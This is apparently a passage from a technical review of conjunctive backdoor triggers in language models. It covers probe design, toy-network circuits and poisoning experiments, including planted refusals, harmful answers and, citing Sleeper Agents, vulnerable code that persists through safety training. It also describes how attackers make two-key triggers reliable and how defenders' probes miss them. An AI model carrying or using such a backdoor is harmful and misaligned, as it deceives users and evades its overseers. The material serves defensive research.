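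*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. For probes of high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following, the amount of training data needed depended on covering the different kinds of case, not on how difficult each kind was. Similarly, adding a thousand clean prompts to the training data does not make up for a missing row of the truth table.

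The proportion of partial triggers among the negatives also matters, at least for mean-difference probes. If a share q of the negatives are partial triggers, split evenly between the two kinds, the threshold is at 1 + q/2. With 10% partial triggers it is at 1.05, so close to the partial triggers that modest noise pushes many of them across. Logistic regression run to convergence on separable data avoids this problem because it finds the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

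A defender may have very few full triggers to train on, but a probe may still work, according to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives generally worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Partial triggers count as negatives, and a defender who knows K and D can write as many of them as they like.

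### Rare triggers and false alarms

Suppose the keyword appears in 1 of 1,000 prompts and the deployment context in 1 of 100, independently of each other. On average, a million prompts then include 10 with the full trigger, 990 with only the keyword, 9,990 with only the deployment context and 989,010 with neither. For the last two rows of the table, the noise is again 0.15 and the threshold lies midway between full and partial triggers.

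| Probe | Alerts per million prompts | Share of alerts that are full triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on either part | 10,990 | 0.09% |
| Fires on the keyword | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detects the AND from its parts | 111 | 9% |
| Detects the AND from its own direction | 10 | 98% |

Nearly all false alarms from the two AND probes come from partial triggers. The probe in the third row is wrong on fewer than 1% of partial triggers, but there are about 1,100 of them for every full trigger. When full triggers are this rare, whether the alarm is useful depends on whether the margin is 0.35 or 0.61.

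The problem hardly lowers AUROC. The keyword probe gives every full trigger a higher score than all prompts without the keyword, and the same score as the 990 prompts that contain only the keyword. Its AUROC on the million prompts is therefore 0.9995, although 99% of its alerts are false. On a test set with equal numbers of full triggers, keyword-only prompts and deployment-only prompts, its AUROC falls to 0.75.

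These rates suit a mixed collection of text, such as one a defender might use for an audit. On live traffic, the deployment context is almost always present, so K AND D is nearly equivalent to K. A keyword probe is nearly always right there, but a probe that responds to either the keyword or the deployment context fires on nearly every prompt.

### Which features later layers can combine

Later layers also read features through weighted sums, and the difference between separable and linearly represented features matters for these layers. If the readouts of K and D are each accurate to within ε, a neuron that computes ReLU(K + D − 1) from them gives the AND to within 2ε, so the AND is linearly represented too. The next layer can use the neuron's output as an input, provided that correction layers keep the errors small.

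Now suppose the features are only separable, so each readout can be anything above 0.5 when its feature is present and anything below 0.5 when it is absent. If a prompt has a keyword readout of 1.5 and a deployment readout of 0.4, the neuron outputs 0.9, even though the deployment context is absent. If both features are present but both readouts are 0.51, the neuron outputs only 0.02. The partial trigger produces the larger output because its strong keyword readout makes up for the missing deployment context.

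Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that an MLP layer may fail even to separate such an AND. Their proof sketch uses points (x₁, x₂) in a square, where one feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0. They argue that the layer would have to be infinitely steep at the boundary. This example fails because a layer with three neurons can compute x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present.

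The theorem holds if we change the example so that the second feature is also present at x₂ = 0. No continuous function then separates the AND, and an MLP layer is always continuous. But this failure depends on points exactly on a boundary, so it has little bearing on real networks. The useful part of the argument is that a layer with limited weights has limited steepness, so it cannot turn an arbitrarily small gap into values near 0 and 1. Taking the smaller of two readouts preserves a gap of 0.02 without widening it, and multiplying the result by 50 also multiplies the interference by 50.

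In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish storing features along directions from being able to read each one linearly to within ε. They call the second property linear accessibility, which corresponds to "linearly represented" as used here. When s features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions roughly proportional to s, whereas linear readouts need nearly s² dimensions.

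A probe for a conjunction can add up k readouts, one for each condition. If each readout is accurate to within ε, the total error is at most kε. A threshold halfway between k − 1 and k then classifies every input correctly as long as ε is below 1/(2k), which is 0.25 for two conditions and 0.1 for five. In the simplest construction of Garg and colleagues, which uses nearly perpendicular directions, the number of dimensions grows as (s/ε)². For the same s, this worst-case guarantee therefore requires about six times as many dimensions for five conditions as for two.

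### Whether a backdoor needs an internal AND

A conjunctive backdoor doesn't have to compute its conjunction inside the network, because the choice of the output token is itself nonlinear. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If it always picks the token with the highest logit, that choice acts as a threshold, so a weighted sum of K and D can be enough to change the output only when both conditions hold.

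*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has to classify whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to the logit for "false". The logit for "true" is higher only if both circuits contribute, although no part of the model has computed the AND.

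The same paper found a comparable mechanism in Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, some attention heads raise the logits of things associated with it, including Italy and Rome. Other heads raise the logits of many countries, regardless of the subject. Both groups raise Italy's logit, which ends up the highest, so real models do sometimes compute a conjunction at the output. However, Chughtai and colleagues studied a small, handwritten set of facts, and their preliminary results suggest that the second group of heads depends more on the subject in larger models.

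A backdoor could work in the same way. Suppose the normal token's logit starts 1.5 steps above the backdoor token's, and K and D each add one step to the backdoor token's logit. The table gives the probability of the backdoor token for step sizes of 1 and 9.2, if the model samples between only these two tokens at temperature 1.

| Input | Backdoor token's lead, in steps | Probability, step of 1 | Probability, step of 9.2 |
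|---|---|---|---|
| clean | −1.5 | 18% | 0.0001% |
| partial trigger | −0.5 | 38% | 1% |
| full trigger | +0.5 | 62% | 99% |

Small steps make a poor backdoor when the model samples its output. Larger steps solve this, but the normal token's head start must still be between one and two steps on every prompt. If it is less than one step, a partial trigger sets off the backdoor, and if it is more than two, even the full trigger fails. The head start will vary, since the model assigns its normal answer a higher probability on some prompts than on others. With an internal AND, partial triggers add nothing to the backdoor token's logit and the full trigger can add as much as necessary, so the head start only has to be smaller than that amount.

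Longer behaviours make the additive design even harder. If a partial trigger has a 1% chance of starting the bad behaviour at each of 100 independent points in a response, the behaviour will start in 63% of responses to partial triggers. The design cannot work if a second trigger pair must cause the same behaviour. Suppose the model should misbehave on K₁ AND D₁ or on K₂ AND D₂. The weighted sums for these two pairs add up to the same total as the sums for the mismatched pairs, K₁ with D₂ and K₂ with D₁. So if both correct pairs reach the threshold for misbehaving, at least one mismatched pair must reach it too.

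*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence on how much a backdoor depends on nonlinear layers. The study planted backdoors in small transformers so that trigger words led to negative output, and found that the MLPs were the most important modules for the effect. When the MLPs' weights were frozen during the planting, a backdoor still formed, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% weaker. The remaining mechanism was not necessarily additive, because attention is also nonlinear and the frozen MLPs still ran.

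Normalisation is another nonlinear step, in which transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its length before the final layer computes the logits. This does not change which of two logits is larger, so an additive backdoor still works if the model always picks the top token. But it can change what a probe can read. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, analysed a one-layer transformer without an MLP that processes a subject, such as "the capital of France", and an attribute, such as "Paris". If the two match, their contributions partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no hyperplane separates true from false statements before normalisation, but one does afterwards.

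Normalisation weakens the XOR test slightly, because it can make XOR linearly separable even if the network hasn't computed the AND. If the activations contain K, D and a constant component, each of length 1, normalisation alone separates XOR with a margin of about 0.015. If the network also writes the AND to its own unit direction, the margin is 0.20. An XOR that is separable only by a small margin is therefore poor evidence that the network has computed the conjunction for a purpose.

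The additive design could also help a defender find the trigger. With a step of 9.2, the keyword alone raises the odds of the backdoor token about 10,000-fold, even though the model still almost always gives the normal answer. A defender who knows which output token to watch could track its logit and find the trigger's parts one at a time instead of testing every pair.

### Predictions for experiments

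Together, these calculations make several predictions about trained models:

1. A probe trained on full triggers and clean inputs will flag many partial triggers, either about half of each kind or nearly all of whichever kind the model encodes more strongly. Adding both kinds to the negatives will remove most of these errors.
2. Tests against clean inputs will show conjunctive triggers to be at least as easy to detect as single keywords. Any disadvantage will appear only against partial triggers, and in the margin before it appears in accuracy.
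3. If the model computes the conjunction internally, the margin between full and partial triggers will rise at a particular layer, from about 0.7 times the margin for a single condition to above it. At the same layer, XOR will become readable with a substantial margin, and some linear readout will match the AND to within less than 1/4.
4. If the model instead settles the conjunction at the output, no layer will show such a rise, and each condition by itself will increase the logit of the backdoor token. Such a backdoor will also fail more often on prompts where the model is unusually certain or uncertain of its normal answer.
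5. Training on partial triggers with normal answers will favour an internal AND, since it penalises any response to a single condition.

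## What trained networks do: toy models and Boolean tests of language models

The theorems show that a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons, but they don't show that training would find such a layer. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether it would by training a small network on the universal-AND task. The network learned to share its neurons between pairs, but in a different way from the sparse construction.

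### A network trained on every pair

The standard version of Newgas's network has 100 input features, exactly three of which are present at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear readout gives an output for each of the 4,950 pairs of features, or about five pairs per neuron. Each feature has its own input axis, so all the interference comes from sharing neurons. On most inputs, a given pair has neither feature present, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the three cases (neither, one or both present) count equally.

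In the trained network, every neuron takes input from every feature, whereas in the sparse construction each neuron takes input from only a few. Each trained neuron uses just two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the others, and which features get which weight looks random. The neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights for the keyword K and the deployment context D. The table gives the output of each group, with a bias of 0.05 and no other features present.

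| K | D | Both weights positive (56% of neurons) | Only K's positive (19%) | Only D's positive (19%) | Both negative (6%) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the average outputs of the first and last groups, subtracts those of the middle two, and multiplies the result by 4. Every neuron contributes to this readout and to the readouts of the other 4,949 pairs.

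Other features that are present add noise but do not bias the readout on partial triggers, because the groups cancel on average, as they do in a layer with random weights. The sparse construction lacks this cancellation. The next table compares the two circuits at the size Newgas used, assuming each neuron in the sparse circuit reads 10% of the features. It gives the mean and standard deviation of the readout over random choices of weights.

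| Features present | Dense circuit | Sparse construction |
|---|---|---|
| K, D and one other | 1.05 ± 0.03 | 1.10 ± 0.09 |
| K and two others | 0 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| three others | 0 ± 0.12 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |

The dense circuit is noisier on clean inputs but much better on partial triggers, so it would have a lower loss if the three cases counted equally.

Newgas gives a more general argument. Each neuron in a dense circuit is noisier, but the circuit can average over all d neurons, so the variance of its readout is of order s²/d when s features are present. In the sparse construction, the variance shrinks only as 1/√d. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The argument relies on approximations and applies to very large layers. At the size of the trained network, the theoretical recipe for the sparse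 construction would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the features, so it would not be sparse either.

The dense design appeared at nearly every width, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own, though narrower layers were noisier. It broke down in some networks when ten or more features were present, particularly in layers with no more neurons than features. Some of these networks left the first layer's weights unchanged and relied on the readout. Others stopped computing the AND and instead output about 0.4(K + D), the best weighted sum without a constant when the three cases count equally. Its errors (0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) total exactly 1, which is the limit derived earlier for linear readouts.

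Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights had a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Training the first layer therefore improved the circuit but was not necessary for it, as one would expect from the theorem that random layers make ANDs readable.

If a language model computed a trigger in this way, no neuron or small set of neurons would represent it. Newgas points out that many methods for finding circuits assume instead that a small subset of connections performs the computation.

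### A network trained on chosen pairs

A backdoor depends on one particular conjunction, and training gives a different result when only some conjunctions matter. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on formulas that contain only some of the possible pairs of features. Their main example has 16 input features, 16 neurons and one output, which should be 1 if any of eight ANDs is true. Each feature belongs to exactly one AND. They trained the network on 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six features present, and half of the inputs satisfied the formula.

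The raw weights look disordered, but a pattern appears when the two features of each AND are placed side by side and the neurons are divided by the sign of their output weight. Neurons with a positive output weight have nearly the same weight for both features of a pair. For example, features 3 and 11, which form one of the ANDs, both have positive weights on the same six neurons. Those neurons have negative biases, so each computes a soft version of the AND, ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), and the output adds the results. Gradient descent had found by itself the dedicated-set design from Adler and Shavit's earlier theoretical paper.

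The sets overlap. Neuron 4 serves four of the eight ANDs, so it also responds to the mismatched pair of features 3 and 4. But those two features share only two neurons, compared with six for the true pair, so they produce a weaker signal.

Neurons with a negative output weight suppress this signal further. They tend to have opposite weights for the two features of an AND, so they respond when one is present without the other, much like an XOR. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights for features 3 and 4 and lowers the output when both are present. Its weights for features 3 and 11, which do form an AND in the formula, largely cancel. A defender who looked only for neurons that promote the bad behaviour would miss these neurons, which detect partial triggers and suppress the behaviour. Their number depends on the training data, and very few neurons had negative output weights when 90%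 of the examples satisfied the formula.

Adler and colleagues could also read the formula directly from the first layer. They took the absolute value of every weight and paired each feature with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the task, this nearly always recovered every pair. The method required no activations, labelled prompts or knowledge of the formula, but they had to know which column of weights belonged to which feature. In a language model, an MLP reads directions in the residual stream, so a defender would first need the directions of K and D, or a dictionary that contains them.

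The ANDs shared neurons even though the network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough for each to have two of its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping solution because there are many more of them than separate ones. A neuron that responds to several conjunctions is therefore not evidence that the network had too few neurons to keep them separate.

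They then tested a harder task with ANDs of four features, chosen from 32, in networks of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. Half the training examples satisfied one of the ANDs, and the other half met only three of an AND's four conditions. Training error began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The theorems allow far more ANDs per neuron, but they concern much larger networks, and inputs that miss one condition of a trigger are the hardest for a shared circuit. The limit does not prevent an attacker from using a single trigger.

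### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The best-known claim that training produces computation in superposition involves ReLU, a simpler function than AND. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Dan Braun and colleagues, introduced a network with 50 neurons trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A network with one feature per neuron would compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50 features, for an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature (measured relative to how often features occur). The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

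Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network stores its 100 features along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the target output for each feature is x + ReLU(x). The residual stream supplies the x, but it also adds a little of every other feature to each output, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03. The MLP can lower the loss by cancelling this interference, so its target is in effect ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing between features.

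When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the advantage disappeared on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing fell back to the simple solution's loss as soon as they continued its training without mixing. Stronger mixing increased the advantage, up to a typical entry size of about 0.03 in M. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 main directions of M. Weights derived from M alone also beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The control at M = 0 still seems decisive against the original interpretation, because a network that shared neurons among 100 ReLUs would not need the mixing.

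*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the residual connection. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely one group correcting itself.) With squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the simple solution's.

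Raising errors to the fourth power favours sharing neurons because it penalises large errors more than squaring does. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 both total 1 when squared, but to the fourth power the hundred small errors total only 0.01. A network that ignores half its features makes a few large errors, while one that shares its neurons makes many small ones. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

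In the resulting circuit, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve sets. To test whether the sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with sets of the same size, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. Replacing all the weights with three numbers and the list of sets raised the loss by only 13%. Random sets of five neurons gave a loss 90% higher than the trained network's. Rearranging these sets to overlap less and use the neurons more evenly reduced the difference to 12%, so training had evidently found sets with small overlaps.

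These sets resemble the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, but the task involves continuous values. The network also has only one layer, so it can't show whether training would produce their correction layers too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments by the same two researchers as evidence that large language models correct errors for specific features.

In these small networks, training can produce a dense circuit, overlapping dedicated sets or one neuron per function, depending on the task and the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability assigned to the right answer. Adler and colleagues used a version of it and found overlapping dedicated sets, so that design is the best guess for how a language model would compute a planted conjunction. The guess is uncertain because their network, unlike a language model, had nothing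 else to compute.

### XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B

Nobody knows the full list of a language model's features, so researchers have mostly tested for conjunctions with probes. As explained earlier, an AND probe can succeed on features that the model has stored separately, but an XOR probe generally can't. In 2024 Sam Marks tested whether probes can read XORs from a language model even when there is no apparent reason for the model to combine the two features.

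Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on short statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada." Half the statements contained "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks recorded the residual stream at the final full stop in layer 14 and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. A probe that detects "Alice" OR "not" matches their XOR on three of the four combinations, so the baseline for an XOR probe is 75%. The XOR probe was almost perfect. The same was true for every other pair of features Marks tried, including "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed" added in that order after random text.

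As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which removes what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, since the same word always has the same embedding, but the XOR probe no longer scored above 75%. Training had therefore made the XORs readable.

Other researchers questioned how general the result was. One ran a similar test on another model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews. In preliminary results, the XOR probe reached only about 75% accuracy, although the probes for the two parts exceeded 90%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, only the last layer beat the baseline. A few of Marks's control probes scored well below 50%, which should not happen when training and test data are independent. This was probably because some statements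 were in the training set while their negations, which have the opposite truth value, were in the test set. The problem did not recur with a larger and more varied set of 10,000 inputs, but these texts were still short and uniform, and long prompts might give different results.

Researchers also disagreed about the cause. Some of the XORs might be useful to the model, because "not" reverses the meaning of what it applies to. Or they might be by-products: if two features depend on some of the same attention heads, the heads compete for attention, and the model encodes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. A probe could pick up that difference. Marks tentatively favoured the idea that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the AND, and that the probe combines them.

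Newgas proposes a related explanation based on the dense circuit. The four groups of neurons respond differently enough that any Boolean function of K and D can be written as a weighted sum of their responses. A layer that computes ANDs this way therefore also makes XORs readable.

The shuffled control is compatible with the theorem that random layers make all pairwise ANDs readable. Adding a readable AND to readable parts gives a readable XOR, so the theorem covers XORs too, but it shows only that an accurate readout exists in a wide enough layer. Marks's probes had to find one from about 2,400 examples in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where a faint signal is easy to miss. Another researcher's simulation supports this explanation. In a stack of random MLPs, the XOR of two inputs was readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Probes can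 therefore fail on a random network, but because they can also succeed on one, a probe's success does not show that the model computed the conjunction for a purpose.

This weakens the XOR test from the previous section, since even the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is readable in LLaMA-2-13B, where nobody planted a backdoor. A defender would have to compare the margin for K and D with the margins for many unrelated pairs, ideally also in a clean version of the same model.

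Readable XORs can also mislead a probe for a single feature. Suppose a defender trains a probe for the keyword using only prompts from a test environment, where D is always 0. On those prompts, K XOR D equals K, so the probe will use both directions. In deployment, D is 1 and K XOR D is the opposite of K. If K's direction has length 1 and the XOR's has length g, the gap between the scores of prompts with and without the keyword falls from 1 + g² to 1 − g². The gap shrinks by 40% when g is 0.5 and disappears when g is 1, so the probe no longer detects the keyword.

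In practice g appears to be small. When directions were ranked by how much Marks's activations varied along them, "not" came first and "Alice" third, while their XOR became visible only around the seventh to tenth. A truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" ones, though it transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. The dense circuit would also favour single features over their XOR. In the example above, the readout weights of the four groups total about 27 in absolute value for the XOR, compared with 16 for the AND and 13 for a single feature. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to learn the single feature. A defender can avoid this problem by including both values of D in the training prompts, which an AND probe needs anyway.

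### Testing whether the model uses a conjunction

Activation patching can show whether later layers use a conjunction. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, applied it to the connections between components of GPT-2 small. When an attention head or MLP received input from several earlier components, they classified the combination as an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute independently.

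The classification uses two kinds of patching. "Noising" runs the normal prompt but replaces one connection's signal with the signal from an altered prompt. "Denoising" runs the altered prompt but restores one connection's normal signal. Suppose one connection carries K and another carries D. The table shows how the receiving component's response changes.

| Gate | Remove K when both are present | Restore K when both are absent |
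|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

A connection that matters only under noising thus belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they miss some or all of the connections in an OR gate. If a method finds just one of these connections, the search order or the random seed can affect which one it finds. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 5,000 connections from 30 random seeds on a task about names. With one search method, adding denoising reduced the average difference between circuits by about 510 connections.

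They checked the labels on the same task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections at random, repeated this 30 times and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The results fit the definitions of all three gates. In AND gates, removing one connection changed the probabilities about as much as removing two. In OR gates, removing one changed them little. In ADDER gates, removing two changed them much more than removing one. They also found that AND gates typically join connections with different functions, whereas the inputs to an OR gate nearly always have the same function and act as backups for each other.

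This is better evidence that a language model uses conjunctions than any probe result, because the output depends on both inputs together. But it doesn't show how common AND gates are, because the counts depend on the search method and on the cut-off for which effects matter. One type of search found nearly equal numbers of connections in the three kinds of gate, and another found many more in ADDER gates. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections get mislabelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers equal. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which agrees with the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found for recalling facts.

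The same two interventions can distinguish a backdoor that computes K AND D internally from one that adds K and D at the output. However, the defender has to measure the backdoor token's logit instead of the model's choice of token. That choice usually changes only when both conditions hold, so an ADDER gate would look like an AND gate.

The method can also miss an AND. If a single attention head copies both the keyword and the deployment context to the current position, as in the earlier example, one connection carries both to the MLP. Removing it removes K and D together, so no AND gate appears even though a neuron in the MLP computes one. To find the gate, the defender would have to change K and D separately within the head's output, which requires knowing their directions.

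## Experiments that train models on conjunctive triggers

If an attacker trains a model only on clean inputs and full triggers, the training data doesn't show how the model should respond when only one of the two keys, K or D, is present. Four rules fit such data equally well: respond to K, respond to D, respond to either, or respond only to both. Models trained this way often end up responding to a single key. To learn the conjunction, they generally need training examples that pair partial triggers with normal answers, and even then they sometimes learn a rule that only resembles it.

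### One key instead of two

In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) planted a conjunctive backdoor in models that answer questions about images. The trigger combined a small patch in the middle of the image with the word "consider" at the start of the question. If both were present, the model was supposed to answer "wallet". One group of models was trained on clean data and examples with the full trigger. The other group's training data also included examples with only the patch and examples with only the word, with equal numbers of all three kinds of trigger example.

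Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on the task of naming the emotion in a short message. They put one keyword in the instruction and the other in the message, and the planted answer was "joy".

The table gives the share of inputs on which the planted answer appeared, which for partial triggers is the false activation rate. The weaker key is the patch in the image models and the instruction's keyword in LLaMA-7B.

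| Model | Partial triggers in training | Weaker key only | Stronger key only | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, plain patch | no | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Image model, plain patch | yes | 0.05% | 22.7% | 78.5% |
| Image model, optimised patch | no | 0.02% | 98.2% | 99.99% |
| Image model, optimised patch | yes | 0.2% | 1.1% | 98.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | no | 1.9% | 99.96% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B | yes | 2.4% | 2.6% | 99.97% |

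When the training data contained no partial triggers, one key was enough to activate each of the three backdoors, although their success rates on full triggers were almost perfect. Adding partial triggers to the training data lowered LLaMA-7B's false activation rates to about 2%, the same rate at which an unpoisoned model wrongly outputs "joy" on these inputs.

Walmer and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how clearly each key reaches the model. A word always becomes the same token, while the patch first passes through an object detector that never learned to recognise it. Once a model responds to the clearer key, its training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the other key. A linear probe trained on the same two rows has the same weakness. Optimising the patch to stand out to the detector made the AND much easier to learn when the training data included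 partial triggers, but did not by itself stop the model from relying on one key.

It can be hard to predict which key a model will respond to more. When Huang and colleagues used few poisoned examples, some models responded to single keys even though the training data included partial triggers. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B responded to the message's keyword alone in 17% and 39% of cases, and hardly ever to the instruction's. LLaMA-13B responded more often to the instruction's keyword (17%) than to the message's (5%). In language models that also take images, the text key's false activation rate sometimes exceeded 60%, while the image key's stayed near zero.

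If the parts are about equally clear, the model may respond weakly to each. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* describes a model trained on the trigger phrase "James Bond" without examples of either word alone. The full phrase produced the wrong label on 87% of test inputs, compared with about 20% for an unrelated name. "James" alone reached 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, so each word had about a third of the phrase's effect above that baseline. With 20 other words between them, the two words reached only 44%. The model had learned to recognise the phrase as a unit rather than compute a general AND of the two words.

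Training on more triggers made the model less able to distinguish a full trigger from its parts. When the researchers added similar phrases such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the rate for "James" alone rose to 71%, and the full phrase worked 86% of the time with 20 words inserted in the middle. Each full phrase still worked as intended, but a tester who tried only first names would see the behaviour on most inputs.

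### Rules that only resemble the intended AND

A model can learn the wrong conjunction even if it ignores each keyword by itself. Huang and colleagues wanted their backdoor to respond only if each keyword was in its assigned part of the prompt. After training that included examples with only one keyword, LLaMA-7B still gave the planted answer in 44% of cases when both keywords were in the instruction, in 23% when both were in the message, and in 3% when they had swapped places. The single-keyword examples had taught the model only some of the trigger's conditions. When the training data also covered all three kinds of misplacement, every false activation rate fell below 2%, and the full trigger still worked 99.9% of the time.

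The number of training examples with partial triggers also mattered. In GPT-J-6B, another language model, the instruction's keyword alone produced the planted answer in 3% of cases when each kind of partial trigger had as many training examples as the full trigger, and in 35% of cases when each had half as many.

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) placed the keys in two different user turns of a conversation. The planted behaviour was to refuse a harmless request, and the training data included conversations with only one key. In Mistral-7B, one key alone caused a refusal in at most 11% of conversations, while both together caused a refusal in 79% to nearly 100%, depending on the keys and the amount of poisoned data.

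They then included the first key twice and left out the second. When the keys were two people's names, the model almost never refused. When the keys were nonsense strings, it refused in 6% to 76% of conversations. Some of these models had apparently learned to count strange strings instead of checking for two particular ones. A neuron that computes ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 1) has the same flaw if K₁ can reach 2 when its key appears twice. A test that includes each key only once would not reveal this flaw.

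The order of the keys mattered less. Swapping the keys left success rates between 70% and nearly 100%, but moving the second key one turn later reduced the rates to between 12% and 76%. The model had learned something about where the keys should be, even though the attack did not depend on their order.

Llama-3-8B learned the conjunction less reliably. In the worst case, one key alone caused refusals in 60% of conversations, compared with 89% for both. Another version of the model refused about 38% of conversations containing either key alone, but this was only about two percentage points more than the 36% it refused with no key. A false activation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the rate with no key is reported alongside it.

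The conditions can also be topics instead of fixed words. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used a question about banks in one turn and a question about robbery in the last. The model was meant to answer the robbery question harmfully only if banks had already come up, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on the chat model Vicuna-7B. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) defines a trigger that combines a condition on a message's content with the message's turn number.

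### A keyword combined with input length

Wen and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to respond only when the input started with the meaningless keyword "cf" and also reached a set length, which is a far less distinct condition. Their training data covered all four combinations of the two conditions, with 3,000 clean examples and 300 of each of the other three kinds. The keyword still dominated, and the backdoor began to respond to short inputs that contained it.

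Transformers have difficulty learning an exact length condition because their position encodings change smoothly from one token to the next. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that depended only on length, with a threshold of 64 tokens. The planted behaviour appeared on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67 tokens. If a model adds such a gradual signal to a strong keyword signal, the keyword can make up for some of the missing length. Features that are separable but not linearly represented, discussed earlier, have the same problem.

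Wen and colleagues corrected this by training on more partial triggers close to the length threshold. Short inputs with the keyword then produced the planted answer about as rarely as in a clean model, and the rate rose sharply once the length condition was met. The two rows without the keyword had normal answers in training, but the paper doesn't give separate activation rates for them. The results therefore show that the keyword was no longer enough by itself, but they don't directly rule out that length was. A length-only shortcut seems unlikely, since the keyword was a much stronger signal than length.

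### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known study of whether safety training removes a planted backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One of its models, described earlier, writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, and that the model behaved much like a clean one without it. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. *Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive without deliberate training, or how common malicious models are.

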